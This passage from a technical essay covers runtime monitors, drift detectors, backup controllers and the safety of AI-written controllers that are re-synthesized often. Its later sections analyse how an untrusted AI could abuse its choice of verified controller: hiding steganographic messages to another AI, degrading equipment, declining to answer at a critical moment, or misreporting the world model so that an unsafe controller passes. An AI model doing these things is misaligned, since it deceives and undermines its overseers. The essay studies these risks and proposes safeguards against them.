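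An obvious monitor would check whether the level exceeds m, but it would sound the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Checking the invariant also comes too late, because the proof guarantees safety only while the invariant holds. ModelPlex therefore produces three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks that each command is one the proof allows.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the model can explain the change between two consecutive measurements. In the tank, the new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, with some tolerance.
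- The *prediction monitor* assumes that the plant may deviate from the model by a stated amount, and checks that it will still be safe at the next decision.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and the controller acts every 4 seconds. The controller monitor allows a net inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in an extra 0.1 litres per second, the total would reach 100.4 litres, so the tank overflows before the model monitor can detect the fault at the next measurement. A prediction monitor that accounts for an extra 0.1 litres per second would have limited the commanded flow to 0.4 litres per second, and the level would have reached exactly 100 litres.

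A theorem prover derives the model monitor from the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. An onboard computer could not check this statement fast enough, because the model contains loops and differential equations. The prover therefore finds a formula in ordinary arithmetic and proves that it implies the statement. During operation, the computer only has to evaluate the formula with the measurements inserted. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested verified monitors of this kind on robot hardware.

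ModelPlex cannot remove the need for assumptions. Its prediction monitor requires a limit on how far the plant can deviate from the model, and Mitsch and Platzer say no safety guarantee is possible without one.

A neural certificate may also be too large to verify everywhere in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents a monitor that checks the certificate during operation, over a region ahead of the plant's current state.

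### Alarms that come too late

On the icy road, a model monitor would detect the problem after a tenth of a second of braking. The vehicle should have slowed to 19.4 m/s or less, but it is still travelling at 19.7 m/s. It is then 34.0 m from the obstacle and needs 64.7 m to stop. To prevent the collision, the alarm would have had to come at least 68.7 m before the obstacle, which allows 2 m for reaction and 66.7 m for braking.

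A monitor that watches the vehicle's motion can test an assumption only when the vehicle does something that depends on it. It cannot measure how well the vehicle can brake until the vehicle brakes, and gentle braking may not be enough. On level track, the Talerddig train's lightest brake setting needs a friction coefficient of about 0.03, and full braking needs about 0.09. RAIB estimated that the rails provided about 0.06. The driver braked gently during the approach and noticed no wheel slide until the full brake application.

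A test can also bypass the part that has failed. The day before the accident, staff checked the train's sanding system by pressing a test button and recorded a pass. The button used a separate electrical circuit, so the test could not reveal the faults in the circuit that operates the sander during braking.

The vehicle could test the road by briefly braking hard while the obstacle is still 100 m away. This would slightly reduce speed and comfort, and the road might be slipperier further on. At Talerddig, the estimated friction coefficient fell from 0.06 to 0.035 within 300 m of the intended stopping point. A guarantee would still need a limit on how quickly grip can change along the road.

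### Statistical drift detectors

Statistical drift detectors can detect slow drift long before any measurement contradicts the model. One common type, the *cumulative sum*, keeps a running total that adds the amount by which each reading exceeds a reference value, subtracts any shortfall, and resets to zero whenever it would go negative.

Suppose that with the cooling off, the server room warms by an average of 0.30 °C per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the proof covers rates up to 0.5. Engineers set the reference at 0.32 and the alarm at a total of 0.10. If the average rises to 0.34, the total grows by about 0.02 per reading, and the alarm sounds after about six readings, while the room is still well inside the envelope. If the average stays at 0.30 and the readings are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 100,000 readings.

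Real readings are rarely independent. For example, a busy week for the computers raises all the readings together and causes more false alarms. The detector also needs several readings after the change begins. Brakes that weaken over months provide data from hundreds of stops, but a patch of ice may provide data from only one. Such detectors are useful for scheduling maintenance or a new proof, while sudden changes need a margin or a backup.

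### When the backup shares the fault

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle must detect that its operating conditions have changed and determine what the change means for safety. The usual response, as in the Simplex architecture, is to switch to a backup controller.

On the icy road, the backup is full braking, which fails together with the main controller because both proofs assume braking at 6 m/s². The Talerddig train had the same weakness. Its emergency brake had a separate control system, which protects against an electrical failure, but it applied the same braking force as the normal brake to the same slippery rails.

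Ariane 5 carried two identical measuring units running the same software. The standby unit failed at most 72 milliseconds before the active one, for the same reason. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised a culture that prepared for random hardware faults, which a duplicate can handle, but not for design errors.

A shared assumption can account for most of the risk that a main controller and its backup both fail. Suppose each fails independently on one journey in a thousand, so that both fail on one journey in a million. If an assumption they share also fails on one journey in 10,000, and both controllers fail whenever it does, the combined risk is about 101 in a million. Making either controller more reliable would hardly reduce it.

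A backup is better when it does not depend on the same things as the system it backs up. A British rail standard cited by RAIB lists three measures for low grip: reducing speed, treating the surface of the rails, and using brakes that do not depend on grip between wheel and rail. At Talerddig, an emergency sander that worked without the driver would have been such a backup, if it did not share the automatic sander's faulty circuit.

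Engineers can also prove the backup safe under more pessimistic assumptions, such as braking of only 3 m/s². The backup then has to take over before the main controller can use its shorter stopping distance, so the vehicle benefits from the more optimistic assumption only if it has recent, reliable evidence of good grip.

### Saving part of a certificate

A change in conditions in one place need not invalidate the whole guarantee. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) studies a simulated robot in a warehouse with slippery floors. A neural certificate proves that the robot has at least a 0.88 probability of going from room 4 to room 5 without hitting a wall. Then someone spills water in room 2, and nobody knows how the robot would move there.

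The certificate is a function C with a value of at most 1 at the start. It works like the supermartingales described earlier, so the probability that the robot reaches a place where C is at least c before it reaches its target is at most 1/c. If c is the lowest value of C in the changed region, the robot therefore avoids the region and completes its task with a probability of at least

min(ρ, 1 − 1/c)

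where ρ is the original guarantee. In the example, the new guarantee is 0.70, which corresponds to a c of about 3.3. It holds whatever the water does to the robot's movement, because the calculation treats entering room 2 as a failure.

Lutz and colleagues needed no new training, and in their experiments the method reduced computation by a factor of about a thousand compared with complete recertification. But the method requires knowing where the change is. If the whole floor becomes slippery, the changed region includes the robot's starting point, where C is at most 1, and no useful guarantee remains.

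A new obstacle can invalidate a certificate even if the plant has not changed. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle and repair the certificate only inside it. They first try to keep the existing controller. If that fails, they adjust the controller and the certificate together. As a last resort, they retrain both within the box. They also check every crossing into and out of the box, because two certificates that are valid separately may not be compatible at the boundary.

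In tests on four benchmark systems with five new obstacles, the repair method restored the guarantee in every case, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 200 m in ten seconds, so it needs a safe way to wait while the repair runs. Lv and colleagues intend the method for lasting changes in mostly stable places such as mines, where a vehicle passes the same new obstacle many times. They consider a shield more suitable for obstacles that soon disappear.

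## When frequent re-synthesis puts the AI back in the loop

The server-room controller described earlier reads the temperature once a minute. If an AI replaces that controller once a year, each version responds to about 525,600 readings, none of which the AI had seen when it wrote the program. If the AI replaces it every minute, each version responds to a single reading, which the AI may already know. Writing a program that only turns the cooling on now amounts to the AI turning it on directly, even if the program comes with a proof.

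Operators have good reasons to replace controllers often. Their equipment ages, they install new sensors, and they adopt new goals. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a deployed controller as "a fixed artifact in a world that keeps changing".

### Whether replacement can keep up

Three periods determine whether *re-synthesis*, producing and checking a replacement after deployment, is fast enough:

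- R, the time it takes to measure the plant, write a new controller, verify it and release it,
- H, the period for which the current guarantee holds,
- D, the time until drift uses up the margin in the current proof.

R must be shorter than both H and D. D was ten months in the server room, where the warming rate rises gradually as operators add computers, but it is less than a second on a patch of ice. If new measurements in the server room take two months and the proof takes a few minutes, the operators have almost eight months to spare.

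*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) measured much of R for controllers written by language models. In the main test, a simulated robot whose moves sometimes slip sideways has to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. Before each run, a program builds a probabilistic model of the new map and checks the current controller, a short list of rules, against it. If the controller fails, the program tries others from a library. It asks the language model for a new one only if none passes.

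Checking a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. With generation switched off, the library was enough for about 85% of the runs in three hand-picked sequences and about 95% in randomly drawn ones. A library therefore shortens R and keeps the AI out of most decisions. For a single new map, a conventional algorithm computed a controller faster than the language model wrote one. The model's controller saved time overall only when it was reused, after about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

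When no controller passes, the program postpones the run. This happened in a version of Pac-Man, where all 13 attempts to write a controller for longer games failed. Postponing works for a delivery robot, which can wait for its next job, but not for a power grid. The requirements were also loose, allowing up to a 30% chance of hitting the moving obstacle on the way to each goal.

Frequently replacing controllers can destabilise a plant even if each controller works well on its own. Suppose a plant has two state variables. At each step, one controller moves it from (x, y) to (2y, 0), and another moves it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings the plant to rest at (0, 0) within two steps. If they alternate, a plant that starts at (0, 1) goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, doubling its distance from (0, 0) at each step.

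Replacing controllers repeatedly is safe if every version preserves the same invariant. For example, the vehicle never hits the obstacle if each controller maintains s ≥ v²/(2b). Stability also requires a condition on the updates, and *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) provides one. The designer gives each update a budget in advance, such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so that the total never exceeds 2. For a given budget, the new controller must react less strongly the further the plant is from its target. If no candidate qualifies, the old controller stays in use.

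### Guarantees that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving controllers for a limited time, which deliberately makes H finite. A controller that misses its next verification hands over to a safe mode, so nobody can leave it running for years on an outdated model.

A shorter period is also easier to verify, because errors in the verifier's bounds have less time to grow. The crude verifier described earlier gives ±58 after ten steps but only ±2.25 after two.

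But a proof that covers only the period is not enough. A vehicle at 20 m/s with 30 m to go can hold its speed for one second without hitting anything. It then has 10 m left but needs 33.3 m to stop. As in the Simplex architecture, the safe mode must still work from every state in which it might have to take over.

Renewing the proof also does not reduce the total risk unless new measurements justify a better model. Suppose a supermartingale certificate starts at one in a million and rises on average by at most one in a billion with each one-minute step. A proof for one year limits the risk to 0.053%. A proof for one day limits it to 0.00024%, but 365 such days add up to 0.089% because each renewal adds the starting value again. Even that total holds only if each day begins in one of the permitted starting states.

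Shorter periods also give the AI more decisions to make. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that shorter periods make proofs easier but leave less time to produce the next one, and says the right balance depends on the application. Autonomous driving is an example with short periods. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, verify a vehicle's intended movements while it drives and keep fallback manoeuvres ready. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) works much like black-box Simplex and falls back on the fail-safe path verified one step earlier.

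The safety check has to finish on time however many road users are nearby. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) therefore starts with a rough, cautious check and refines it while time remains.

When controllers are re-synthesized this often, re-verification is the same as a shield. It can still prevent collisions, but people have no time to study each controller before it runs, and the chance to do so was a large part of the reason for having the AI deliver a controller.

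### Influence through the choice of controller

An untrusted AI could pick a verified cooling controller that keeps every room within its limits but wears out the compressors. It could also use the program's numbers to hide a message to another AI, a technique called *steganography*.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes two remedies, proving that the solution is unique or limiting the information in the AI's choice of solution. Both restrict how many bits the AI controls. Even when the solution is unique, the AI controls one bit, because it can still decline to answer.

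An AI that can choose freely among N valid controllers controls log₂ N bits per release. Suppose engineers fix the form of the controller and let the AI set two parameters, each to one of about 1,000 values. That makes about a million combinations, or 20 bits. With one release a year, the AI controls 20 bits a year and has to choose them before that year's events happen. Releasing every second raises the total to about 631 million bits a year (79 megabytes) and lets the AI respond to events as they happen.

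Even when there is only one solution, the AI can still choose whether to supply it or decline. That choice leaves one bit per release, or 31.5 million bits a year at one release per second. The number of bits does not measure the possible harm, since an AI could force a grid onto its less efficient backup controller by declining once on the hottest afternoon of the year. Keeping the last controller in service while its proof remains valid would reduce this threat.

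A safety specification alone almost never determines a unique controller. In the server room, an AI choosing among the safe thresholds from 20.0 to 26.5 °C in steps of 0.1 has 66 options, or about six bits of choice. Adding an objective can narrow the options. If the specification also requires the highest safe threshold, the only answer is 26.5 °C. Under standard conditions, the linear-quadratic regulator is also unique once engineers have fixed a linear model and the penalties for error and control effort.

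Ordinary software can already solve such problems, so nobody needs an untrusted AI for them. For harder problems, somebody has to prove that no better controller exists, which usually takes more work than proving one controller safe. Two different controllers may also perform equally well.

Neural networks leave far more room to encode information. Reordering the 64 neurons in one layer of the racing drone's network, together with their connections, does not change its behaviour, so their order can encode about 296 bits. A simple program can remove this information by sorting the neurons into a standard order. Information could still be encoded in the weights, because small changes to them may alter the behaviour only slightly and still pass the proof.

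A more practical approach is to take the final choice away from the AI. In Arya and colleagues' framework, the rules can permit several actions in the same state. If the rules meet the requirements even with the worst permitted choices, any permitted action is acceptable. A conventional program then ranks the actions, and the controller takes the highest-ranked one that the rules permit. The AI still influences which actions are on the list.

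### What has to stay fixed

Successive releases remain finished products only if the AI cannot change the standard they have to meet. People therefore have to keep control of the specification, the world model, the proof checker and the authority to release. Dalrymple's gatekeeper workflow provides for all four.

Human review limits how often new controllers can be released. If each review takes one working day, a single team can approve about 250 releases a year, so an AI with 20 bits of freedom per release controls 5,000 bits a year. If a controller is released every second, people can only approve a whole class of controllers in advance.

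Most recent systems in which language models adjust controllers during operation are less strict. Du and Chan (2026) survey them in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and find that the guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast control loop. They favour a middle position in which the model changes targets, limits or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a certified controller acts every few milliseconds. Their stability argument, which they call "a design template, not a theorem", assumes that the language model's errors are bounded.

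*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests such a supervisor on a simulated distillation plant. The language model proposes new targets every 5 to 15 minutes. Before each proposal takes effect, a program copies the plant's simulated state, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine fixed constraints that the AI cannot edit. This forecast is weaker than a proof because it can miss violations that occur after the 30 minutes or result from disturbances it did not include.

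The benefit was also limited. Without *model predictive control* (repeatedly planning ahead with a mathematical model) underneath it, the AI did worse than simple conventional controllers in every test with a disturbance. The paper recommends keeping model predictive control as the default for local regulation and using the language model only where the plant needs a new plan.

In *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026), a language model proposes changes to the rules, including safety rules, of a controller that defends a computer network. A deterministic program accepts or rejects each change based on tests with simulated attacks. The paper acknowledges that passing these tests does not guarantee safety under other conditions. *Code to Control* (2026) goes further by having a language model rewrite the controller after each episode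 in response to the measured score, without any model of the plant to check the new version against.

### Updates to the world model

The world model is the hardest of the four to keep fixed, because drift is the main reason for replacing a controller and a drifting plant needs a new model. An AI that may update the model can get a bad controller approved without finding a flaw in the checker. If it reports that the server room warms by at most 0.3 °C per minute when the true maximum is 0.5 °C, a threshold of 26.7 °C passes verification. The real room can then reach 27.2 °C, above its limit of 27 °C.

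An honest AI can make the same mistake after a few weeks in which the computers never ran at full load. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns of similar errors in robots, whose plans can pass verification while relying on outdated perception or missing assumptions about contact.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a system with this weakness. Language-model agents tune a controller for machines that pull a continuous sheet of material over rollers. Each change must first be tested in simulation, where it has to respect the motor limits, improve performance and tolerate some error in the plant's properties. During scheduled downtime, another AI agent refits the simulator to operating data, so AI maintains both the controller and the test it must pass.

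The validation used a second simulation instead of a real machine. Its friction coefficient was 15, compared with only 10 in the simulator used to approve the changes. Two rounds of tuning still reduced the typical tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for model predictive control. The tuning evidently worked despite the inaccurate model, but good tracking in two scenarios doesn't show that tests in a simulator with friction set a third too low would rule out a dangerous change.

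Ammann wants people to keep auditing the models, because full automation would expose the result to the AI's mistakes or hidden aims. A program could save the auditors some time by automatically accepting any update that only widens a range, for example from 0.5 to 0.6 °C per minute, because the new model still includes everything the old one allowed. If an update narrows a range, the proof no longer covers some possibilities, so the update should need independent measurements and a person's approval. An AI could still misuse automatic acceptance by widening ranges until no useful controller passes, but this would reduce performance without making the plant less safe, as long as the plant has a safe mode.

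### Rules for changing an approved controller

Regulators already face a version of this problem. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that every update to an automated vehicle requires verification and validation, or at least an analysis of what changed. It proposes a separate supervisor that checks the vehicle's plans during operation, partly to cope with frequent updates.

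Another route, available for medical devices under US law since December 2022, is a *predetermined change control plan*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For instance, a plan for an insulin pump might let the manufacturer adjust a dosing parameter within stated limits after a specified test, but it would not cover a new purpose for the pump.

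Such a plan suits verified controllers well because the regulator approves the range of changes and the test only once. This limits what each release can change and keeps the AI from changing the standard. The limits in the plan then matter more than how quickly any single review is done.

Aviation is more restrictive. EASA's guidance on machine learning has so far concentrated on models that developers freeze before approval, not on models that keep learning in flight. Developers can train a new version on the ground, but they must then assess the change and repeat the affected verification. This is slow enough that an AI that writes flight controllers remains a designer rather than part of the control loop. The FDA's route could be much faster, and the plan would then have to limit how often the controller changes as well as how much. If the plan let an AI write a new dosing rule after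 every glucose reading, the FDA would in effect be approving the AI as the controller.
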